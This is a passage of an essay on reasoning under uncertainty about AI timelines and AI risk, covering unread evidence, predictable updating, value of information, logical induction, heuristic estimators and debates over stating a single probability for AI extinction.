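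Eder and Brössel more helpfully suggest treating evidence of evidence as information about what a person has seen and how they reason from it. A forecaster who hears that a respected engineer has become convinced that a new AI method works can estimate how likely that would be if the method worked and how likely if it didn't. Those two probabilities give her a likelihood ratio, so she doesn't need a general rule about evidence of evidence.

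### Evidence that a person does not have

Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, argues that unread evidence threatens a great many beliefs, especially controversial ones. In one of his examples, Holden thought carefully about government spending and economic growth fifteen years ago and reached a firm view. Then he had a family and a busy job. His old reasons still seem right to him, but he now searches online and finds hundreds of articles and books on the question that he hasn't read, some of them against his view.

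Milburn (2023), in *Unpossessed Evidence*, sets out three arguments that Ballantyne gives for doubting that Holden's belief is reasonable. All three use the idea of a defeater, which is information that makes an otherwise reasonable belief unreasonable. A defeater may be evidence that the belief is false, or a reason to think the original evidence for it was poor.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise |
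|---|---|---|
| Meta-defeater | Evidence that a belief has a defeater relative to some body of evidence is a defeater relative to any body of evidence. | Holden has evidence that his belief has a defeater relative to some body of evidence he lacks. |
| Overlooked defeater | Reason to think one has very likely missed defeaters is itself a defeater. | Holden has reason to think he has very likely missed some. |
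| Doubtful fairness | Reason to doubt that one's evidence is a fair sample of all the evidence is a defeater. | Holden has reason to doubt that his is. |

The next premise in each argument is that Holden has nothing to cancel the new defeater, and the conclusion is that he should give up his belief. Milburn rejects all three arguments.

Milburn disputes the first premise of the meta-defeater argument. Suppose a reader reads an objection to a view about government deficits, switches sides, and then reads an objection to the new view. The reader may not know what to think, but hasn't learned that nobody could have good evidence either way. Almost any claim looks doubtful to someone who has read only its critics, so Holden learns very little from the existence of such one-sided evidence.

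The overlooked defeater argument fails at its second premise. Milburn imagines Isa, a historian of philosophy who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease but has read hardly any of the research. She has no reason to think the research she hasn't read refutes this link. Everyone lacks most of the evidence on almost every question, including those they have got right, so this lack can't distinguish good beliefs from bad ones.

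The argument from doubtful fairness treats evidence like the answers in an opinion poll. Ballantyne calls a sample fair if every sample of the same size was equally likely to be chosen. But one article can refute a hundred others, so a random selection may represent the evidence badly. Milburn says that someone studying free will would learn more from twelve classic articles and two classic books, recommended by specialists who disagree with each other, than from the same number of each chosen at random. This is a good reason not to read at random, but it doesn't help a reader whose whole reading list came from one side.

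Milburn rejects Ballantyne's arguments but thinks unread evidence can defeat a belief when competent people think it counts against that belief. In one example, Pat, a sixteen-year-old, reads a book by B. F. Skinner, spends months looking for flaws, and becomes convinced of Skinner's theory of behaviourism. Pat then hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked the theory and persuaded some psychologists and linguists. Milburn says that Pat can no longer take behaviourism for granted, because that would mean assuming Chomsky is wrong without having read him. By contrast, someone browsing in a second-hand bookshop can ignore an 1865 book on the flat Earth, because its author had no real chance of being right.

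Milburn's conclusion is about taking a claim for granted, and Pat could stop taking behaviourism for granted while still thinking it probably true. Suppose Pat's credence in behaviourism was 90%, and Pat thinks a critic of Chomsky's standing would persuade other specialists with probability 0.3 if behaviourism is true and 0.8 if it is false. Hearing that such a critic has persuaded them then lowers Pat's credence to about 77%. If Pat had assumed all along that such a prominent theory would have serious critics, most of that drop should have happened earlier.

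Milburn also considers whether Holden could dismiss the new articles because he has always answered objections before. He could if he had answered enough of them and the unread ones were similar, but he doesn't know either of these things. He could find out by reading a few of the articles specialists consider the strongest, which would take a week instead of a year.

### Critics who never existed

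Ballantyne extended this reasoning to arguments that nobody has made. *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci, 2012) describes a talk in which he asked his audience to think of people who could have become philosophers but chose other careers, and of philosophers who died young. He argued that if a group of them had examined our best arguments for some philosophical claim, using methods we accept, they would very likely have given us a defeater for it. He concluded that we should take seriously the possibility that some of our philosophical beliefs are not rational.

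Ballantyne doubted that sharing our methods would guarantee that these imaginary philosophers agreed with us. He argued that people who say they have a conclusive argument also need reasons to think it is conclusive. Pigliucci found Ballantyne's argument ingenious and asked what anyone could do about it, since nobody can consult people who don't exist. According to Pigliucci, Ballantyne wanted to argue for more humility without ending in complete scepticism.

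Even if the missing critics would very likely have found an objection, this doesn't show that our credences are too high. Suppose a philosopher has 80% credence in some claim. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the critics would have lowered her credence to 75%, and a 30% chance that they would have failed so thoroughly, or found such good supporting arguments, that it would have risen to about 92%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is about 80%, so she should stay there. To show that she should lower her credence, Ballantyne would have to argue that this average is below 80%.

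One reader asked Pigliucci why imagined critics were needed, since we could simply ask whether a counterargument exists. Imagining the critics suggests a way to estimate how likely a counterargument is, which is more informative than knowing that one is possible. If a field has had only twenty researchers, and each new arrival has overturned something, the forecaster should expect the next twenty to do the same.

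### Evidence people should have had, and arguments they cannot answer

Some philosophers think that evidence can undermine a belief even when the believer hasn't heard of it. In an example by Gilbert Harman, a woman reads a true report that a political leader has been assassinated. Everyone around her has heard false denials, which she missed. Many people feel that she doesn't know about the assassination, although her belief is true and well supported. Harman thought that she lacks knowledge but is still justified.

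Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues against this middle position. In his view, philosophers must either hold that the denials she missed don't affect her knowledge or accept that they also make her belief unjustified. The second option means that what other people can reasonably expect someone to know affects whether that person's belief is justified.

If someone publishes AI timelines for a living and has never looked at the best-known critics, readers can fairly complain and give the forecasts less weight. But the forecaster can't adjust a credence for evidence she doesn't know about. Once she hears that the critics exist, she can use the likelihood ratio as before.

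In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl argues that someone can know a claim to be true, study an argument against it, find no flaw in any step, and still know that the argument must be wrong somewhere. For example, many people can't find the division by zero in a false proof that 1 equals 2, but that shouldn't make them doubt arithmetic. Fantl applies the point to controversial beliefs too.

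He adds that being an amateur can make it easier to hold firm, because an amateur's failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that there is none. Suppose an argument starts with a 5% chance of being sound. If an amateur would miss the flaw in 90% of unsound arguments, finding no flaw raises this to only 5.5%. For an expert who would miss it in 20% of them, the chance rises to about 21%. (Both figures assume that neither reader would wrongly find a flaw in a sound argument.) Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur protects knowledge in this way. The calculation supports Fantl as long as the amateur has good grounds for the initial 5%, as amateurs do in arithmetic. An amateur's low starting probability for an AI argument is much more likely to be a mistake, since it may come from the same lack of expertise.

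### Who looks for the arguments

The number of known arguments on each side of a question depends partly on how many people have looked for them. Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who defended Laplace's rule against Davidson, has raised this problem with arguments about AI catastrophe. One small community has produced most of the arguments that catastrophe is likely, and far fewer people have looked for arguments on the other side.

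Uneven search effort can greatly reduce how far a lopsided set of arguments should move a credence. Suppose 100 people look for arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and five look for arguments that it won't. Each searcher has a 30% chance of finding a persuasive argument if their side is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. A reader then comes across 25 arguments for catastrophe and one against. On average, the first group would find 30 if AI will cause a catastrophe and 20 if it won't, so 25 is about equally likely either way. If the searchers work independently, the whole collection has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of catastrophe. A reader who started at 20% should move to about 24%, rather than close to certainty.

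People who accept the case for danger could reply that the community's size is itself evidence for it, since many members joined because they found the early arguments convincing. This has some force, but people also join communities because of friends, jobs and funding. They could also reply that AI companies would gain a great deal from a convincing refutation and can easily afford one. If the companies had tried hard and failed, that would be substantial evidence of danger. But they may not have tried, since they can carry on without answering their critics. Karnofsky's worry also applies here, since people with devastating counterarguments might find the subject too silly to engage with.

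A better reply is that it doesn't matter who found an argument once somebody has checked it. This holds for proofs, which can be valid even if their authors badly wanted the conclusion. But most arguments about AI are not proofs, and depend on choices of examples, assumptions and analogies. A reader who has checked every step may still not know which equally reasonable choices would have supported the opposite conclusion.

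A forecaster can adjust for unexamined arguments before anyone finds them. She might imagine fifty capable sceptics studying the question for a year, and estimate how their work would change her credence. If she expects it to lower her credence from 20% to 15% on average, her credence should already be 15%.

For unknown AI methods, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Someone with a strong argument that an obscure method will work could start a company instead of publishing the argument, while a sceptic has less to gain from keeping quiet. Published arguments may therefore make new methods look less promising than they are.

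### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, discussed the same constraint in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even though they had expected better models.

Carlsmith begins by arguing that a rational person can sometimes predict in which direction new evidence will move them, although people sometimes deny this. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them more confident. A small rise to 100% is very likely and a huge drop to zero is very unlikely, so the probability-weighted average is still 99%. Similarly, the forecaster with the unread report has a 75% chance of dropping to 10% when she reads it, but this gives her no reason to lower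 her credence now.

It is irrational to expect your credence to rise or fall on average. Carlsmith gives an example from when GPT-6 was still a distant prospect. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because GPT-6 doesn't feel real yet, they may say 10% today and then jump to 50% when it turns out to be scary smart, as they expected.

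Such a person could lose money. Suppose they wrongly predict that a scary smart GPT-6 would take them only to 20%. They would then happily promise to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, if GPT-6 turns out that way. When it does, they value the ticket at $50 and have to hand it over for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about the end of the world.)

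Carlsmith had made a mistake of this kind himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then. Together these implied that, if he saw such systems built, he would still give humanity about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

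Nobody should also think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will ever become x times as large. If someone at 1% had a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, their expected future credence would be at least 2%, when it should equal their current 1%. Bouchard put AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%, and so had to be more than 99% sure that no argument or discovery would ever raise that figure to 10%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

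People who refuse to consider an argument until it has the right credentials should still give its conclusion some probability. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who keeps a claim's probability below one in a thousand until a paper in *Nature* supports it. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would take the sceptic above 1%, that possibility alone should put them above one in a thousand today. They can still reasonably wait for the paper before reading about the subject.

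A person can think a disaster unlikely and still reasonably expect to become more worried about it. Carlsmith credits his colleague Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat going down a river. The passenger gives an 80% chance that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to be fatal, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passenger will probably see no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. If there is a sign, the risk will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely and that it carries a small risk should expect to worry more as AGI gets closer. But a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has made a mistake, either then or earlier.

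The constraint applies only to future credences that a person expects to be reasonable. Someone afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Similarly, if the forecaster knows that well-written reports always take her to 50%, whether or not they are sound, then reaching 50% after reading one is evidence only that it was well written. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

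Carlsmith also warns against enforcing the mathematics too strictly. Asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, a person might answer one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. It would be silly to accuse them of a ten-billion-fold error, since neither number came from a worked-out set of beliefs, and the constraint assumes that people have already finished their reasoning. When an earlier estimate now looks far too low, he advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number, even if the old beliefs implied that such a move was almost impossible.

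### Resilience and the value of reading

Knowing that an unread argument exists may affect how firmly a person should hold a credence, even if it leaves the credence unchanged. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance that a new method will lead to AGI by 2036. One has read nearly everything on the subject and expects any further reading to leave her at 18% or 22%. The other has read two blog posts. He thinks a month of study would have a one-in-three chance of raising his credence to 50% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 5%. Both satisfy the constraint, but her credence is much more resilient than his.

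John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds to what Keynes called the weight of the argument. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later used "resilience" to mean how little a probability changes when one takes further facts as given. The philosopher James Joyce has connected the weight of a person's evidence with how stable their credences remain as more data come in.

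A person's probability doesn't show how far new evidence would move it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives 50% to heads on the next toss, and so does someone who has no idea how the coin is weighted. After ten heads in a row, the first person is still at 50%, while the second, using Laplace's rule, is at 11/12, or about 92%.

When a forecaster who thought she had read everything discovers a body of serious work she had missed, her credence usually becomes less resilient, even if its value stays the same. The exception is work that could not change her mind, such as another restatement of an argument she already knows.

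Resilience matters because it affects whether further reading is worthwhile. Suppose a foundation could spend $10 million preparing for a new route to AGI, and the preparation would be worth $30 million if the claim about 2036 is true and nothing otherwise. At a credence of 20%, the preparation is worth $6 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the foundation should not fund it. Now suppose the foundation could first read the report from the start of this section, which has a 25% chance of raising its credence to 50%. The preparation would then be worth $15 million on average, a gain of $5 million after costs. Otherwise, the foundation would still not fund it. Reading the report is therefore worth a quarter of $5 million, or $1.25 million.

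The foundation would need a credence above one in three for the preparation to be worth its cost. It would gain nothing from work that could only move its credence to 18% or 22%, because it would make the same decision either way.

Irving J. Good proved in 1967 that evidence that takes no time or money to obtain never makes a person's decisions worse on average, provided they use it correctly. But reading takes time, and people can misjudge what they read. An amateur who would find any polished report convincing might do better to pay a specialist to check it.

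The reports most worth checking aren't always the most likely to be right. Suppose the foundation, still at 20%, hears of a strange proposal that it thinks has only a 10% chance of being right. If the proposal were right, the foundation would raise its probability to 80%, and the preparation would be worth $24 million, which is $14 million more than it costs. If the proposal were wrong, the foundation would drop to about 13% and do nothing. Reading the proposal is therefore worth a tenth of $14 million, or $1.4 million. That is slightly more than reading the report is worth, even though the proposal is much more likely to be wrong.

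## How can an estimate be well founded before the reasoning is done?

Mathematicians are often confident that a statement is true long before anyone proves it, and they become more or less confident as they learn about related results. For example, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. This proof tempted Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), they found that standard probability theory does not determine how much to raise it.

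### The assumption that people know every consequence

In the standard theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

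An ideal Bayesian can't learn anything from an argument based on known facts. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. Most physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from Einstein's explanation, because it would have considered every possible theory and its consequences from the start.

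The philosopher Ian Hacking complained in 1967 that the theory's standard is too strict for real people. A common argument for the theory is that anyone who breaks its rules can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also win for certain against someone who hasn't, and it seems harsh to call someone irrational for not having done the calculation. Hacking wanted to hold people only to the implications they already know about. Irving J. Good, who had recognised the problem by 1950, later used "dynamic probability" to mean a probability that changes through thinking alone. In chess, for example, the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of that result changes as they work through the possible moves.

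Under these proposals, a person can be uncertain about mathematics without being irrational. The proposals don't specify what probability to start with, or how much an hour of thinking should change it.

### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a partial answer called logical induction. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the market has to set prices before the proofs arrive. The traders are all the computer programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly. The prices are acceptable if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

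Suppose the market keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for later and later digits. A trader can sell one share in each statement. About one in ten will turn out to be true, so the trader makes an average of 20 cents a share and can keep doing so forever. The price has to approach 10 cents to prevent this, unless some quick method can predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set such prices. Each day the program simulates more traders, keeps each within a budget and combines their trades. It then looks for prices at which the combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. In the long run, the prices become logically consistent and reflect many patterns well before anyone has proved them. They also come to meet the constraint from the previous section, that a credence should equal the average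 of the credences one expects to have later. Here the constraint applies to changes that come from thinking as well as from evidence.

We can infer little from these guarantees about any particular forecast made today. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and the market would still pass the test, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a limited number of days. The results also mostly concern endless sequences of similar statements, whereas "AGI will arrive by 2036" is a single claim. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the prices may take a very long time to become good, and they call their method "ultimately impractical".

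A forecaster can still use the idea to check her own habits. If a reader could have made money for years by always betting that AI would pass tests sooner than she predicted, she should predict earlier dates, even if she doesn't know why the reader's rule works. But this check requires a long series of forecasts with known outcomes, and she can't use it to judge a new argument.

### Starting from a default

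Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, studied how people can make a reasonable estimate now and improve it one argument at a time. Their starting point is a habit that mathematicians already have. If someone knows the probabilities of A and of B but nothing about how they are related, they provisionally treat the two as independent:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

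They then revise the result if they notice a connection.

The prime number theorem implies that about one in ln x whole numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a trillion, ln x is about 27.6, so a random whole number just below a trillion has a default probability of 1/27.6, or 3.6%, of being prime. If we learn that the number is odd, the probability doubles to 7.2%, because nearly all primes are odd but only half of all whole numbers are. If we then learn that it isn't divisible by 5, the probability rises to about 9%, because this rules out a fifth of the remaining candidates, none of them prime.

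| Test | Chance of passing | Probability of a prime before the test | Probability if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it odd? | 1/2 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Is it free of the factor 5? | 4/5 | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Is it free of the factor 3? | 2/3 | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| Is it free of the factor 7? | 6/7 | 13.6% | 15.8% |

A number that fails any test has zero probability of being prime. In every row, the chance of passing multiplied by the last figure gives the probability before the test, so there is no reason to change the estimate before seeing the result. Testing all 78,498 primes below a million would settle the question. Someone who has done only two of these tests knows that one of the remaining 78,496 may well prove the number isn't prime, but their estimate should still be 9%.

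The default can also come from the tests. One number in two is divisible by 2, one in three by 3, and so on. If we treat the tests as independent, the chance that a number passes all of them for the primes below a million is (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/5) × …, or about 4.1%. The true figure is 3.6%, so the estimate is close even though the tests aren't quite independent.

### Estimates that one argument can overturn

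Christiano, Neyman and Xu use twin primes to show how a default estimate can change. If x and x + 2 each have a 3.6% chance of being prime, multiplying the two gives a default estimate of about 0.13% that both are prime. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Other connections between the two numbers partly cancel this increase, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to 0.17%.

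The same reasoning gives a 0.13% chance that x and x + 1 are both prime. This default is badly wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so for large numbers the chance is zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, since a stretch of numbers may happen to contain more or fewer twin primes than expected. The second, which they call defeasibility, is the possibility that somebody notices a connection that changes the whole estimate. The probability covers only the first kind, so a person who multiplies chances in this way can wrongly reach a probability of 100% that infinitely many neighbouring pairs are prime.

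A more subtle case is whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. If cubes were scattered at random, we would expect about one solution with numbers up to 100, a second by 10,000 and a third by a million. The expected number keeps growing without limit, so the default probability that a solution exists is 100%. A search up to a million finds none, but there was about a 5% chance of that even if the cubes were random. Algebra then shows that any large solution must come from a smaller one, which mathematicians worked out centuries before they proved Fermat's last theorem in full. There are no small solutions, so the probability falls from 100% to zero.

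This kind of reversal is unusual. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the default chance of a solution is 2.8%, and the first few corrections change it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. In another case, the default was a better guide than the lack of known examples. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The default calculation predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Nobody found one until 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

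A valid argument can also make an estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the original estimate was closer. It was still right to use the proof, because nobody had a way to know that B and C would both be negative.

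### Turning the method into a program

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, that does this for any mathematical question. It would take a question and a set of arguments and return a number as its best guess, even if it were given no arguments. A program that checks proofs, by contrast, gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof. They listed properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments and giving the same estimate whatever the order of the relevant ones, but they knew of no program that had all of these properties. Logical induction isn't such a program, because its prices wouldn't respond to the argument about twin primes when somebody first pointed it out. They would reflect such arguments only after similar ones had led to good predictions many times.

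*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5, or 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The initial estimate was 12 too high, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the error without calculating digits.

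This depends on how people choose the proofs. The first four digits include a 5 and a 9. If somebody who wants a high total shows only the proofs for those two digits, the estimate rises to 95, which is further from the truth, even though both proofs are correct. A reader who suspects this can adjust for it, as with the lopsided search for arguments about AI catastrophe, but only if they know something about how the other person chose the proofs.

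Christiano and colleagues also found the requirement hard to make precise, because an estimator could satisfy it trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. They instead tried requiring the errors to average out over many questions. For one simple class of problems, they proved that calculating such an estimate with a simple kind of formula is as hard as solving some counting problems for which nobody expects a fast method.

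Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where most of this work took place, has concentrated on the narrower goal of deducing a neural network's average output from its structure. People usually estimate this average by running the network on random inputs. The center wants an alternative partly because a dangerous output may be too rare to turn up in any sample. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried so far, although a simple argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a purely deductive estimate stays very close to 0 until somebody supplies a reason why the other inputs should behave in the same way. The center conjectures, but has not proved, that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would let a deductive method do at least as well as sampling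 in the same time.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved part of this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studies simple networks whose internal settings are random. Their approach approximates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that this takes less computing than sampling if the layers are wide enough and the estimate has to be accurate. In experiments with 256 units in each layer, their best methods did around 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

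Wu and colleagues don't know whether a deductive method can match sampling for random networks that are very deep or narrow. Trained networks are harder still, because training gives them structure that the method doesn't take into account. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center has no clear definition of the kind of deductive estimate it wants and doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate.

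### Why AI timelines are harder than primes

The primes example shows that a person can have a good estimate while knowing that most of the reasoning remains undone. An AI forecaster can therefore give a probability before she has read every argument, but she lacks three advantages that the person estimating primes has.

An agreed default matters most. Anyone who knows the prime number theorem will start at 3.6%. For AGI, Davidson's reference classes only narrowed the chance of its arriving by 2036 to between 1.5% and 9%. More thinking may not narrow that range, because a default for AGI has to come partly from how often research projects succeed, which is an empirical fact. The Alignment Research Center accepts a similar limit in its own work. Its researchers want to deduce how a network behaves, but they agree that some facts, such as how often people ask it for homework help, have to be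 measured.

She also doesn't know how far each argument should move her. Learning that a number isn't divisible by 5 multiplies the probability that it is prime by exactly 5/4, but two careful readers of a report on computing power may disagree about whether it should double their credence in AGI by 2036 or leave it unchanged. She doesn't have a complete list of the arguments either. In the primes example, we can calculate that the remaining tests will change the estimate by zero on average. The forecaster has to judge whether the same is true of arguments she hasn't seen, and other people have chosen which of them she will hear about first.

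Independence is also a less reliable default for AI than for twin primes. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will propose a workable new method by 2030, and a 20% chance that investors will put billions of dollars into some new method soon afterwards. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 4%. But investors are more likely to pay for a method that works. If a workable method has a 60% chance of attracting the money, the chance of both is 12%. This correction triples the estimate, and it depends on the 60%, which is itself a guess. The corresponding correction for twin primes was about 30%, and mathematicians can calculate it.

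The forecaster should still start from some default and correct it for the connections she can see, because she has to give a number and would otherwise be picking one without saying where it came from. But she can't claim that her estimate is as well supported as the 9%. Two people who have done the same two tests on a number near a trillion should agree on 9%, while two forecasters who have read the same reports about AI can reason equally well and still give very different probabilities.

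## Is a single number the right answer at all?

When careful forecasters can't agree even roughly on a probability, some people conclude that nobody should state one. Others would state a range, such as 1% to 30%. A third group would give a single number and admit that it is partly a guess.

### Refusing to give a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic.

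A forecaster could base a probability of extinction from AI on past cases, as insurers do when they price a driver's risk. But nothing like it has ever happened, and critics of such forecasts think that comparisons with the industrial revolution or with extinct animals are no help in judging whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. She could also calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, can work out from them how often large ones occur, and know from physics roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government, so she is left with her own judgement, which the critics describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

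These judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle, and they don't object to academics or companies estimating the risk of extinction. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a forecaster's hunch is not good enough. Someone could privately believe the risk is 10% and still agree that the state should not ban the open release of AI models on that basis. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can usefully forecast milestones, such as test scores or economic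 effects, if they define the outcome clearly. So they give no reason against holding a private credence about an unknown AI method, although such a credence, like an estimate of extinction risk, rests on few past cases and no settled theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record would help. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from a standard score that the first is better. But looking only at the second forecaster's 1% forecasts would reveal the problem much sooner. If those events really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of 500 will happen, and the probability of that would be under 1% if the forecasts were right. Exaggerated probabilities for rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor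 suggest. The harder problem, which they also raise, is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why uncertainty about the risk should count only against restrictions. The reader argued that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about what increases it, and that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for governments, but someone estimating the risk for themselves has to consider errors in both directions.

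### Does the unpredictability of knowledge rule out a forecast?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for refusing to predict. He argued that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can know today what people won't discover until tomorrow, because anyone who knew it would already have made the discovery. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history.

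The physicist David Deutsch extended this to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astronomer Martin Rees had put civilisation's chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. Deutsch objected that a player of Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, whereas we know neither for civilisation, because its survival depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. He added that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even consider them unlikely.

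Popper and Deutsch are right that nobody can predict the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that discoveries will come. The United States has granted more than 300,000 patents a year in recent years, and anyone can safely predict at least 100,000 next year without being able to describe one of them. Similarly, a butterfly collector can use the Good-Turing formula to estimate the chance that the next catch belongs to a species he hasn't caught before, without being able to describe that species.

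Deutsch could answer that patents arrive at a steady rate, whereas AGI may need a particular idea that somebody will have only once. This makes the timing much harder to estimate, but the objection is now that the evidence is weak, rather than that prediction is impossible. It also counts just as much against someone who is sure that AGI won't arrive soon, since Bouchard can't know that nobody will have the crucial idea next year.

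The objection to a single number is stronger when the answer depends on what the discovery turns out to be. Forecasters have at least some history to go on when they estimate whether an unknown method will lead to AGI by 2036, because that depends largely on when somebody finds the method and how quickly others develop it. But the safety of the resulting AGI depends on how the method works, which nobody can know yet.

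### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same unpredictability. On his blog *Marginal Revolution*, he argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, that catastrophe from AI is one "distant possibility" among many, and that people should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that it is a fallacy to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen".

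Alexander looked for a premise that would make the step valid, and tested each candidate on the case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Cowen might mean that hardly anything kills humanity, so the base rate is very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and most people would still worry if one approached. People can also choose a base rate to suit their conclusion. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. Using the inventions as the base rate gives a risk near 0%, while using the species gives a risk near 100%.

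Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But thinking of additional harmless reasons for the aliens' visit would not make them less dangerous. Or he might be treating unproven claims as having zero probability. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they took the lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

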